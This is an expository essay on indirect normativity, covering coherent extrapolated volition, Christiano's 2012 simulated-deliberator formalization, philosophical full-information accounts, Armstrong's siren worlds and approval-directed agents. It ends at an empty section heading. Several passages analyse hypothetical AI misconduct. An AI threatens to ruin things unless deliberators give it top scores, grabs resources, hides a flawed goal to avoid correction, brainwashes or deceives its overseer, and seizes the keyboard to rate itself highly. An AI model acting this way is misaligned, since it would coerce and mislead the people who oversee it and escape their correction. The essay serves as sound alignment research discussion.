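# What deliberating humans are asked to judge when their verdicts define an AI's objective

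## Objectives defined by what people would conclude after reflection

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing the goal of a very capable AI system. Its proponents specify a process for working out what is good, rather than stating the goal directly, and the AI's goal is whatever that process would conclude. In most proposals, the process is human reflection. A person or group would think for a long time, with better information and conditions than anyone has today, and the AI aims at what they would ultimately judge best. A person in that role, real or hypothetical, is a deliberator.

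### The function nobody can write

An AI that chooses among plans needs some way to rank their outcomes. The standard way is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, with higher numbers for better worlds. A world here means a whole world-history, including everything that happens over time, and the function scores that history as a unit. Stating the goal outright would require writing a rule that scores every world-history sensibly, including those with inventions and kinds of minds that no living person has imagined.

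Some goals are easy to specify but would be the wrong ones to give an AI. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. A programmer might be able to code that goal, but a superintelligent system pursuing it would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an imagined AI that learns to make humans smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

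Yudkowsky argues that a longer list of rules does not help much. He treats what people care about as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A programmer who writes down ten moral principles supplies, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. Those copies will be wrong in places, but the larger problem is that U₁₁ through U₂₄₅ get no weight at all. A powerful optimizer will give up any amount of what it does not count for a little more of what it does, so it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. (Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not run on utility functions; the sum illustrates what a short list leaves out.) Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, starts from the same difficulty, that our values seem too complex to program explicitly.

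An AI that simply does what people now ask for can fail to help them, because their requests may rest on errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and hands over box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. Other errors are not about facts. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a woman whose preferences among three cities are circular, and who would make them consistent if she thought about what she could lose by keeping them. Another woman feels a sadistic wish that a co-worker fail, and wishes she did not feel it. In each case, the remedy is roughly to ask what the person would want after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. Indirect normativity defines the AI's goal by the answer to that question.

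### Coherent extrapolated volition and Bostrom's term

Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called his version coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. It is what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. "Extrapolated" refers to the step from what Fred actually asks for to what he would ask for if he knew about box B. "Coherent" refers to agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. The AI should act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and leave options open where the outcome of their reflection is unpredictable.

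Many readers doubt that human values would cohere. *Superintelligence 23*, a reading-group page on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports this worry from a review by Olle Häggström, and one participant replies that incoherent values would trouble any plan for the future, not only CEV. That seems right, though incoherence would be a bigger problem for a plan that acts only where people agree. Yudkowsky wants the failure to be visible and harmless, so an AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should suspend itself or call a programmer. This is a requirement for how the AI is built, and it gives no reason to expect that people's wishes will agree.

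The general term, "indirect normativity", comes from Bostrom, whose book made it standard. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out the book's four ways to select an AI's motives: indirect normativity, specifying the motives directly, "domesticating" the AI by giving it only modest aims, and augmenting a mind that already has decent motives. The term is older than the book. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, already credited it to Bostrom in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), where he proposed what he believed to be the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously end in disaster. In his definition, a simulated person with unlimited computing power scores the whole outcome.

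### Scoring a world by a verdict

The barest form of the definition also comes from Christiano, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. For any world w,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

The right-hand side describes a situation in which somebody would produce the numbers, without giving a theory of value. The difficulty now lies in specifying the "idealized process of reflection", and designs differ mainly in how they do this. They also differ in whom "I" refers to, which is one person in Christiano's version and everybody in CEV.

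Once U exists, at least on paper, the AI should choose the action with the highest expected U. No action leads to one world for certain, so the AI takes each world that might follow, multiplies the world's score by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the results:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(w | do(a)) × U(w).

Here a is the action, the sum is over possible worlds, and "do(a)" means supposing that the AI takes that action. The definition of U does not give the probabilities or specify exactly what that supposition means. Christiano would like to leave such questions to the AI as well.

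The AI is also uncertain about the scores. Suppose an AI must decide whether to drain a marsh for farmland. Drainage works with probability 0.9, and a failed attempt leaves a ruin that scores 0. The AI thinks deliberators are equally likely to conclude that the lost wildlife hardly matters and give the farmland 80, or that the wildlife matters a great deal and give the farmland 10. The farmland's expected score is then 45, and draining has an expected U of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Leaving the marsh alone scores 50 for certain, so the AI does not drain it.

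A third action is to wait a year and find out what people would conclude. If the answer is 80, the AI drains the marsh and expects 72. If it is 10, the AI keeps the marsh and gets 50. The average is 61, so waiting beats both other actions even if the delay loses 3 points. An AI that is unsure of U can therefore have a reason to keep options open and learn about people, without a separate rule requiring it. That reason lasts only as long as delay loses little and the AI can find out the answer.

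### Defining the objective and estimating it

U(w) may have a definite value that nobody knows. The number 2 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰ has about 3 × 10⁹⁹ digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer will ever print it. We still know that its last digit is 6, because the last digits of the powers of two repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 10¹⁰⁰ is divisible by four. Other facts of this kind cannot be worked out, and then we can only assign probabilities. A sensible person who had to bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi would give each digit one chance in ten, although the digit is already fixed.

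An AI whose goal is defined by the deliberators' verdict does not have to simulate their deliberation. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's 2012 proposal, one commenter points out that an AI whose goal is "whatever program X would output" can reason about the likely output without running program X. Some of that reasoning may be easy. People can already tell that deliberators would condemn torture, and an AI that can follow the same reasoning can avoid torturing anyone well before it has any idea of their verdicts on subtler questions.

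An objective of this kind can therefore fail in two ways. First, the AI might predict the deliberators' conclusions perfectly, but those conclusions might be terrible because the reflection went wrong. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky jokes that one could give the name "volition" to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Second, the definition might be sound, but the AI might be unable to work out what follows from it. Making the AI more capable helps only with the second problem.

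The sharpest objection in the LessWrong discussion is that people's ability to reason about the objective U does not show that an AI can. Suppose the definition identifies its deliberator by a recording of a real person's brain. The recording is then replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the recording but nobody can feasibly reverse, and the definition gains an instruction to recover the recording by trying every possibility. The defined verdicts stay the same, and people who know where the hash came from still know that torture would score badly. An AI that had only the formal definition could not work this out.

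Christiano argued that the AI could borrow the models people have of one another, or simply ask people. The objector replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, and wondered what it could ask when nobody knows how to formalize "torture". The objection is strongest against an AI that starts from formal definitions and little else. A system that has learned from a great deal of human writing can already predict fairly well what people condemn. The hash example leaves open whether such a system would treat what it has learned as evidence about U.

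*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, does not expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think. The AI has to keep people safe, gather influence that will be useful whatever they decide, and use it once they have decided, much as a trustee manages a child's inheritance without knowing what the child will want at thirty. The report assumes, among other things, that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe while it pursues complex plans for influence, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait. The proposal depends heavily on both assumptions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had worried that during this waiting period, an AI that knows almost nothing yet about its goal might start by grabbing resources, and do damage that it would later find the deliberators condemn.

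### Four choices every design makes

The phrase "idealized process of reflection" leaves at least four things unspecified, and a designer who ignores one of them still makes a choice about it.

Proposals differ in what the deliberators judge. Under U(w), they judge a whole world-history. They could instead judge a single action the AI might take now, or choose a delegate, a possible future person or system who will judge next. Similarly, a patient's family may judge a surgeon by how the patient's life goes over the next twenty years, a review board by whether the decision to operate was sound, and a colleague by whom she asks for a second opinion. These verdicts can differ, since a sound decision to operate sometimes ends in a death. Some judgments are also harder to make than others. Christiano remarks in the Arbital essay that worlds are so large and complex that we might have to become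 very different people before we could evaluate them, whereas actions are "close to home".

The deliberators also need a way to learn the facts. In CEV the AI contributes what it knows, such as which box holds the diamond. An answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a LessWrong thread about the Alignment Research Center's research, explains when this becomes hard. If human overseers know everything the AI knows, they can rate its proposed actions, and those ratings can be used for training. If the AI understands something they do not, somebody has to get that knowledge out of it first. Similarly, a house buyer who relies on the seller's brochure may judge as carefully as one who pays for a survey, but is less likely to find out about damp.

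Designs also differ in the help they allow. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power. Other designs give the deliberators computers, colleagues or AI advisers. Such help may improve the deliberators' understanding, but it also makes it harder to say whether the verdict is their own, especially if the helper has a stake in it. Another reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* holds that people, rather than competitive pressure to deploy a system, should determine when and how AI enters their moral deliberation.

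Last, a design must say whether the deliberators have to deliver a final verdict or may start a new round of reflection, perhaps under different rules. Another round can correct a bad first one, but it also lets the deliberators put off a decision for years. CEV is designed to allow further rounds. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a first procedure used mainly to find out what procedure people would prefer. They may then rewrite the first one or replace it entirely. He wanted this because he did not trust any programmer, himself included, to get the first version right. The first version may still matter a great deal. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or that each might lead to a different one that would be approved by its own standards.

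## A simulated person with unlimited computing power scores the whole outcome

Yudkowsky described his first procedure in ordinary English. In April 2012, Christiano tried to define one mathematically, precisely enough to put in a program. *A formalization of indirect normativity* starts with recordings of a real person and defines a model of that person, who can think for as long as they like with access to a computer with unlimited power. The AI should maximize the number this process finally outputs.

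Christiano wrote in the proposal's abstract that he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told LessWrong readers that they wouldn't want to run a system with these values. He wanted the proposal to be definite enough for people to say exactly what was wrong with it, and readers responded with specific criticisms.

### From brain data to one number

A volunteer might spend some weeks in a closed room while instruments record her brain, everything she sees and hears, and everything she does. The model of her, H, would be the simplest one that reproduces the record. "Simplest" can be defined exactly, as the first program that fits when all possible computer programs are checked in order of length. Nobody could ever finish that search, but the definition only requires it to have a definite answer, just as the far digits of pi have definite values.

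In *What is paul-boxing?*, a LessWrong thread about what to call the proposal, Christiano later wrote that the closed room had never been necessary. He also answered the worry that minds are fragile, so that a slightly wrong model wouldn't behave like any person. He thinks fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes predictions that conflict with the record and can be ruled out. This argument only covers mistakes that show up in the record, and H has to go on thinking for centuries in surroundings unlike any that the instruments recorded. Two models that make the same predictions about the volunteer's weeks in the room may make different ones about how she would think centuries later, outside it.

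*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay prompted by Bostrom's book, objects that the modeller makes moral choices without admitting it. For example, the modeller must decide whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but someone who could never be hungry might lose some of her sympathy for those who are. Christiano's rule avoids part of this problem because it uses whatever model fits the whole person, so nobody picks her features by hand, though somebody still has to pick the person. The essay also complains that "what is right and wrong?" has turned into "how long do we run the simulation?", which seems unfair to this design because the person inside decides when to stop.

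The second ingredient is T, the computer. Christiano said that T could be the textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. The volunteer types in a program and reads the output, however much computation the program takes.

If the simulated person starts a program that never finishes, the process never returns a number. To protect her while she is learning, Christiano suggested stopping any program that runs for more than, say, a million years. But he wanted her to be able to run programs of any length eventually, which no fixed cut-off permits, and no ordinary program can determine in every case whether another program will finish. One commenter proposed giving T an extra instruction that determines this. Mathematicians can define such an instruction, although no machine could carry it out. It would make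 the AI's reasoning harder, but the commenter thought not by much.

At the end the volunteer, or whoever has taken over from her, returns a number, say between 0 and 1. Christiano explained in the LessWrong discussion that this output is not a utility function, though *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* and many readers take it to be one. A utility function needs a list of the things it ranks, so somebody would have to settle beforehand what counts as a "world" and how the AI should treat probabilities. If the process returns only a number, the deliberators can settle those questions themselves or discard them. They could even give high numbers only to an AI that replaces itself with a completely different kind of system. One participant was still uneasy and asked why a single real number should be enough to express everything that matters in a comparison.

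### How an isolated deliberator learns about the world

The score U(w) takes a world w as its input, but the 2012 definition takes no input. H and T are fixed, so its output is a fixed number, and it is not obvious how an AI could increase it.

It can do so because the computation may contain the AI. Suppose the AI must decide whether to drain a marsh, and the deliberators, wanting to know how things went, simulate the Earth in enough detail to include the AI's own program. If they see it drain the marsh they will return 0.4, and if they see it leave the marsh alone they will return 0.5. The simulated AI runs the same program on the same information as the real one, so the two cannot choose differently. The real AI can therefore reason that if its program outputs "leave it", the number is 0.5. Its rule is to pick the action a with the highest value of

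E[U | this program outputs a].

This rule belongs to a family of theories in which an agent treats its choice as determining what its program does wherever it runs. The one under discussion in 2012 was updateless decision theory. An AI that counted only the physical effects of its actions would conclude that nothing it did could change the number, so it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

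The deliberators receive no letters, camera feeds or reports from the AI. With unlimited computing power, they could try every simple set of physical laws and look for worlds that contain an Earth, a volunteer with the right memories, and an AI with this goal. Many worlds would probably fit, and the deliberators would have to decide how much weight to give each. An advantage of this isolation is that the AI cannot mislead them with false reports.

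One participant doubted that anybody can make a self-contained map of the world and thought any solution has to include observation. Another objected on moral grounds that searching through all those worlds means running some in which people suffer horribly. People outside needn't mind, since nobody actually runs the computation, but the volunteer would believe that she was creating those people, and "no moral human would do it". A more decent volunteer is therefore more likely to refuse to use her only source of facts. She might find a narrower way to compute what she needs, but nothing in the definition ensures that she will.

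The help available inside is as generous as the computer. Christiano expected the volunteer to begin by making herself a very pleasant place to work, and then a community to work with. She could copy herself, emulate other people, or reconstruct people from simulated Earths. The community could build AI systems, improve its own minds and hand the work to successors. When a reader asked what would happen once real humans had changed themselves beyond recognition, Christiano answered that H only starts the process, and that minds of the new kind could run inside it too. Further rounds of reflection are therefore unlimited, but they have no structure except what the deliberators invent. (Later designs build the structure in.)

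The process is weakest at the start, when one ordinary person, alone, has to create colleagues, organise them so that they work well together, and keep her own values steady throughout. One commenter called this far too hard for one person. Another granted that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

Some readers also feared that the computer, T, might manipulate the volunteer to make its explanations easier. Christiano replied that T is a bare machine that runs what she types and has no aims. That answers the worry about T, but the programs she writes could still be dangerous. She may try to build an AI adviser before she knows how to build a safe one, and she has enough computing power to make an unsafe one very capable.

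### What the AI can do with the definition

The AI is supposed to raise the number by acting well, but one participant asked whether it might raise the number some other way. The deliberators study the AI, and the AI knows this, so it can choose its behaviour to influence them. For instance, it might adopt a policy of ruining something they care about unless they return a 1. On further thought, the participant considered this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of output the deliberators produce.

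The first reply was that the deliberators should not listen to the AI. If they never run it inside their own computation, it has no leverage over them, so they should exclude it as they would any other dangerous program. Christiano agreed only for the early stages. He wrote that once the deliberators are powerful enough, they let the AI in "because this is how you control it", since they cannot reward good conduct without observing it. He added that they could watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided on its score. That would expose a threat but would not by itself keep them from giving in to it.

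A later LessWrong post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, reports a new argument against the design and says Christiano agreed it was serious. The post omits the details because the argument drew on "basilisks", thought experiments in which merely reasoning about a powerful AI exposes people to its threats, and the forum did not then allow discussion of them. The post is therefore weak evidence, and the replies are more useful. One argues that blackmail can take over any AI whose designers have not prepared for it, whether or not its goal is indirect. Another argues that the deliberators could notice any problem people can notice today, so only insoluble problems count against the design. On this view, they can stay out of bargaining until they understand it. This assumes that they notice the danger before they simulate the thing that threatens them.

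The AI must also be able to work out something about U. As the cryptographic hash example shows, an AI with only the formula might learn nothing from it. Christiano hoped that the AI would instead look at the world, discover that some people had recorded a brain and written the formula, and draw the same conclusions about U that people draw. He had doubts, because the AI would have to connect the history of its goal with the goal's mathematical properties, and it was unclear whether updateless decision theory permits that inference. The AI would also need a starting assumption about its surroundings, such as that simple programs are more likely to have produced them. If it took this assumption seriously, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives. Christiano expected a properly formulated theory to avoid both problems.

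Computing what U favours might also take enormous machinery, and one commenter imagined the AI consuming the universe to build it. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that controlling the world would serve its goal is probably clever enough to see that it should take control without destroying anything. This commenter worried more that an AI with realistic computing power would never do anything.

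I don't think the reassurance works as it stands, because one of the two inferences is harder than the other. Resources help with almost any goal, so an AI can conclude that it wants them without knowing anything about H. But it can't conclude that it should leave people unharmed without knowing something about what H would think. Christiano's later comment in *What is paul-boxing?* makes a sensible change. He would use a rough description of people only to point to an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", and the AI could later ask them.

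### Whether the deliberator still speaks for anyone

A simulated copy of you would feel the way you would if somebody kidnapped you, locked you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer. The reader who offered this example thought that you might become resentful, fall ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite.

Christiano answered that a volunteer with T is not in a bare box, since comfort and company are among the first things she would arrange. The critic was not satisfied, with some reason, because complete control over one's surroundings is strange in a different way. Small early choices about the environment would affect later ones, so the result might be chaotic. With no deadline, she might create an attractive companion, then other pleasures, and put off the question forever.

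Christiano himself raised a further problem. A person with an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that she is in a hypothetical situation. He wrote that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he were in her place. She and all her colleagues are hypothetical people. To them, the Earth is one more world that somebody might compute, with a few billion inhabitants, and they can create any number of others.

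Another participant argued that if egoism is the right morality, or if people's real values are largely selfish, the deliberators may eventually realise this and direct the AI to benefit them instead of the living humans who built it. The same participant described the scheme as a trade between two parties who cannot meet. The AI can act in our world, but its objective depends only on a number inside the computation. The deliberators control that number and care about our world, so the trade fails if they stop caring about us.

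### Railton, Sobel and Rosati on fully informed advisers

Moral philosophers had already spent years on a similar definition, but of one person's good rather than an AI's goal. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want him to drink clear fluids.

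Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's informed self, is not thirsty, so what he wants for himself would tell us little about what Lonnie needs. Similarly, a person who knew everything would have no use for a library, though his ignorant self might. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want his actual self to want, given the actual self's position. The 2012 definition has no such clause. The volunteer can resolve, before anyone records her, to judge on behalf of the people outside, and H will start with that resolution. But it might not survive a thousand years among simulated friends, which is the egoism worry again, and the only protection is to choose the volunteer well.

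David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) asks whether one adviser could know all of a person's possible lives well enough to compare them. The experience of some lives depends on not knowing the others. An Amish woman who has never encountered other ways of living experiences her life differently from someone who tries it after trying twenty others, so an adviser who remembers other lives cannot find out what hers is like from the inside. Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubts that a mind suddenly holding all of them could weigh them soundly. He also suggests that the adviser might find our ordinary lives so impoverished that it would think us better off dead, much as some people feel about surviving with severe brain damage.

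Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that information affects people differently depending on their temperament and what they are able to appreciate. To take in everything, the adviser would need capacities that the actual person lacks. An adviser with those capacities may be a different sort of person, and it is unclear why the actual person should accept her verdict.

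Unlimited computing power solves part of this problem. The volunteer can create a thousand copies of herself, let each live a different life, and collect their reports, so she doesn't have to hold every life in one head. But somebody must still compare the reports, and the copies will have come to care about different things. The task is also much larger than that of Sobel's adviser, who compares the possible lives of one person. A deliberator who scores a world-history has to weigh the lives of everyone in it, perhaps including kinds of minds that do not yet exist. I think Sobel's last suggestion matters most for an AI's goal, because a powerful AI would act on the score given by a deliberator who pities humanity, whereas an adviser's private pity does Lonnie no harm.

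### Siren worlds

Even careful, kind deliberators make mistakes, and a search for the world-history they would rate highest tends to find one they misjudge. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), with Christiano's proposal in mind.

Armstrong starts with an evil AI whose programmers have left it only one freedom, which is to choose which futures to show human inspectors. If they approve a future, it happens. The AI designs what he calls a siren world. At first the world looks complicated and rather frightening, but something in it makes the inspector curious. As she looks further, she seems to learn what she has always valued, and each doubt leads to new confirmation. The world also contains terrible suffering, at a level of detail finer than she can examine.

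Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the example. The siren world is a possible world whether or not anybody designs it, so an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find it. Armstrong partly accepts the reply that good worlds should be far more common, since making people happy takes less machinery than making them miserable and hiding it. He worries more about what he calls marketing worlds, which get their high rating from their effect on the inspector and need not hide any horror. Puppets can spend their days telling any possible observer how happy they are, which people in a good world don't do, so the puppets' world may be rated higher.

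Suppose each of 1,000,000 possible histories has a true value V and a judging error E, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The deliberators see only the score S = V + E. The largest of a million such draws averages about 4.9, so the truly best history is worth about 4.9 on average. Scores are spread more widely than values by a factor of √2, so the highest score averages about 4.9 × √2 ≈ 6.9. Because V and E have the same distribution, each supplies half of that score on average. The best-looking history is therefore worth about 3.4 on average, compared with 4.9 for the truly best one.

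That is a loss of about 1.4, which is hardly catastrophic. A longer search still helps, because the winner's true value stays at about 0.71 times the best available. The result changes if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The table keeps the values normally distributed and the standard deviation of the errors at 1, and varies only how quickly large errors become rare.

| Distribution of errors | Average score of the best-looking history | Its average true value | Average true value of a random history scoring above 2 |
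|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Exponential tails (Laplace distribution) | 10.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Power-law tails (Student's t, three degrees of freedom) | 81 | 0.06 | 1.4 |

If the errors have exponential tails, a longer search raises the winning score indefinitely, but the winner's true value stays at 1.4. If the errors have power-law tails, a longer search can make the result worse. The winner among ten histories is worth about 1.1, while the winner among a million is worth barely more than a history picked at random, which averages 0. This happens because an error of 60 or 80 turns up more easily among a million histories than a true value of 5. A bounded scale does not help, because squeezing all the scores into the range from 0 to 1 keeps them in the same order, and the same history wins.

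Siren worlds seem closer to the last row than to the first, since a history that takes over the judge's thinking can get almost any rating. They may be even worse, because the calculation treats errors as independent of value, while a world that uses its resources to impress an inspector has fewer left for anything else.

One commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* doubted that anyone could search through universes. Armstrong answered that Christiano's original write-up has the problem, and that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the results of a single choice, glance at the picture and approve. The same commenter compared the effect to overfitting, where a model matches its data so closely that it captures the noise. Armstrong thought the comparison was close but inexact, because here the search optimises for the wrong thing, people's approval, and may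 achieve it perfectly.

The argument applies to the 2012 design, except that deliberators with unlimited computing power would not miss suffering merely because a history is large. Armstrong assumes that the inspector's tests are much simpler than the universe she inspects, so they can miss suffering in the details, but the deliberators could examine every mind in a history. They could still be wrong about what is good, or change their minds under the influence of what they see. The AI would not correct them, because its objective is the score they give, even if that score is mistaken. They could protect themselves by distrusting extremely high scores. In the power-law case, a history's expected true value peaks at a score of around 3 and falls after that, so a deliberator who knew this would reject the history that scores 81.

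Armstrong proposes choosing at random among the worlds people would judge really great, instead of searching for the best one. The last column of the table shows a rough version of this, with a threshold of 2. Under normal errors, the random choice gains less than half as much as the full search, but under power-law errors it is more than twenty times as good. Whether to follow his advice therefore depends on how common very large errors are, which nobody has measured for judgments about whole futures.

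Armstrong also suggests restricting the options. If humanity faced 25 yes-or-no decisions, there would be 2²⁵ possible worlds, or about 33.5 million, and he thinks so few are unlikely to include a marketing world. The protection has to come from how the worlds arise rather than from their small number, since 33.5 million draws with power-law errors would do even worse than a million. Ordinary decisions mostly lead to worlds that nobody has shaped to impress a judge. Armstrong adds the necessary condition that none of the 25 decisions switches on an AI that optimises for the inspector's approval.

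## Rating the AI's next action

Armstrong's remedies limit how widely an AI searches for a world that people would rate highly. In December 2014 Christiano proposed having people rate the AI's next action instead. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur and a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action it could take now if he considered that action at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer, but Hugh is also a deliberator, because Arthur normally acts on a prediction of his considered rating without asking the real Hugh for one.

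### Where the action goes in the formula

An AI that scores whole histories picks the action a with the highest value of

E[U(w) | do(a)] = Σ P(w | do(a)) × U(w),

summed over possible worlds w. An approval-directed AI picks the action with the highest value of

E[U′(a)] = Σ P(Hugh would rate a at r) × r,

summed over possible ratings r. Here U′(a) is how good Hugh would judge the action to be after reflection.

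In the first formula, the action comes after the bar as a condition that changes how likely each world is, so the AI looks for actions that lead to high-scoring worlds. In the second formula, the action is inside the function, so people judge the action instead of the world. The sum covers only Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's opinion.

Hugh still thinks about consequences, and he should rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. But Arthur doesn't look for results that would please a later judge. Suppose Arthur manages a pension fund and could pay for a campaign that would make Hugh fond of risky investments by next year. An AI that aimed for a high rating from Hugh next year would have a reason to run the campaign. Arthur instead considers what Hugh, with his current views, would think of running it, and Hugh would think it was a terrible idea.

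### Leaving decision theory to the deliberators

The formula for scoring histories leaves open what it means to suppose that the AI takes action a, and different answers can lead to different choices. Suppose two copies of an AI control separate pumps on one reservoir. The deliberators give the history 60 if neither copy pumps, 70 if exactly one does, and 20 if both do. A copy might treat the other's choice as a separate fact. If it thinks the other is 90% likely not to pump, it expects 65 from pumping and 61 from not pumping, so it pumps. The other copy reasons the same way, so both pump and the history gets 20. Alternatively, each copy could assume that both will choose alike. It then expects 20 from pumping and 60 from not pumping, so it doesn't pump. The deliberators' scores are the same in both cases, and philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right.

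In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano proposes leaving that dispute to the deliberators. If they rate actions, they have to decide whether pumping is a good idea, and therefore how an AI should reason about its copies. Nobody has to write the answer into the AI beforehand. Until it knows their answer, the AI can give some weight to each conclusion they might reach.

Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat. The engineering is no easier, because the AI still has to work out what its actions would lead to in order to predict what people would think of them. The designers do avoid committing to a theory that might be wrong and that the AI might never correct, but they can't avoid every such commitment. Arthur needs some way of assigning probabilities to Hugh's ratings before it can learn what Hugh thinks about probability.

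The deliberators must also understand an action's consequences well enough to rate it. Christiano replies that U′ only has to be as wise as the AI. If a benefit is so obscure that the AI can't tell whether the deliberators would notice it, then whether they notice it won't affect what the AI does. This is a much lower standard than being able to judge the entire future. But the standard rises as the AI improves, and a deliberator who knows less than the AI doesn't meet it.

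Christiano was less sure that a very capable system would work by comparing actions one at a time. It would also have to decide what to think about, and "maximize expected U" might be a useful principle for organizing its many parts. He didn't know whether "maximize expected U′" could replace that principle, and he considered this uncertainty the best remaining reason to study decision theory.

### What Hugh knows and how he improves

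Unlike the 2012 deliberator, Hugh already lives on Earth and does not have to find it by computation. In the easiest version of the design, Arthur includes a system that answers questions in English. For each action, Arthur asks this system what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

Assuming that Hugh understands the situation skips most of the difficulty. Arbital lists some ways he might learn what Arthur knows. Hugh could have enough time and resources to study Arthur's reasoning, or many imagined copies of Hugh could exchange notes as it develops. He could also approve only of changes to Arthur's thinking that a person can follow. Christiano calls such details "illustrative at best".

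Hugh must use the rating scale well, too. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh could judge actions by what Arthur knew, and give a bad rating for crossing an unchecked bridge even if it holds. He could also make the ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, and 0.995 for a detour. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. With these numbers, Arthur would still drive if Hugh consistently underrated detours by just over 0.005.

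A few hours of one person's thought is little guidance for a superintelligent system, so Christiano would start with simple AI systems and ordinary overseers, then improve both together. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or oversee a more capable successor. Each step would be small, and the previous generation of AI would help people check it. For this to work, the early overseers must approve of handing over to better ones and recognise which ones are better. One reader worried that a manipulator might persuade Hugh to name the manipulator as the new overseer.

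Unlike the simulated volunteer of 2012, someone who thinks for an afternoon at his own desk probably won't stop caring about the real world. But he can work out only so much in that time, so the design depends on AI help to give Hugh enough foresight without changing what he cares about.

### Whether Arthur has a reason to influence Hugh

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains the main attraction of the design with an analogy from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An AI whose goal is to make its utility function output a large number may edit the function. It won't do this if it judges every plan, including the plan to edit, by the function it has now. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to get a good evaluation from a person may deceive or brainwash that person. If it judges plans by what the person thinks now, before any brainwashing, the plan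 to brainwash gets a low score.

Byrnes thinks human pride sometimes works this way. In his example, Alex wants the approval of someone he admires, who prizes honesty. He could get it by tricking his idol into thinking he is honest. But Alex imagines that his idol would be appalled by the plan, so he feels bad about it before he has done anything. Byrnes accepts that Alex might still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons. The example suggests that a generally intelligent mind can have this kind of motive, but it doesn't show how to build an AI in which the motive reliably outweighs others.

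The protection is weaker in a version where Arthur learns what approval means from examples. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, and Arthur predicts what he would enter. Arthur's actions partly determine what Hugh does later, so some predictions can be self-fulfilling. If Arthur expected to seize the keyboard and then enter the highest rating for doing so, seizing the keyboard would have the highest predicted rating. Unlike an AI that maximizes future reward, Arthur has no general drive to bring this about, but an outsider who could enter false ratings might exploit such predictions. Christiano suggests making each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. He wrote that he wouldn't want to use this version where the stakes were high.

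He also expected mistakes to do less damage than in an AI with a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and people will soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error, because anyone who found it might change the goal. A later essay on Arbital extends the claim to what Christiano calls act-based agents. These include approval-directed systems, systems that do what the user would tell them, and systems that learn which actions the user would prefer. Even a very poor model of the user should predict that the user doesn't want the AI to kill him.

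This argument works well for large, obvious harms, but less well for actions that look good and aren't. Hugh's carelessness produces careless work only if his errors are spread fairly evenly over the options. If he badly overrates a few unusual actions, Arthur will pick one of those.

### Searching for actions that Hugh misjudges

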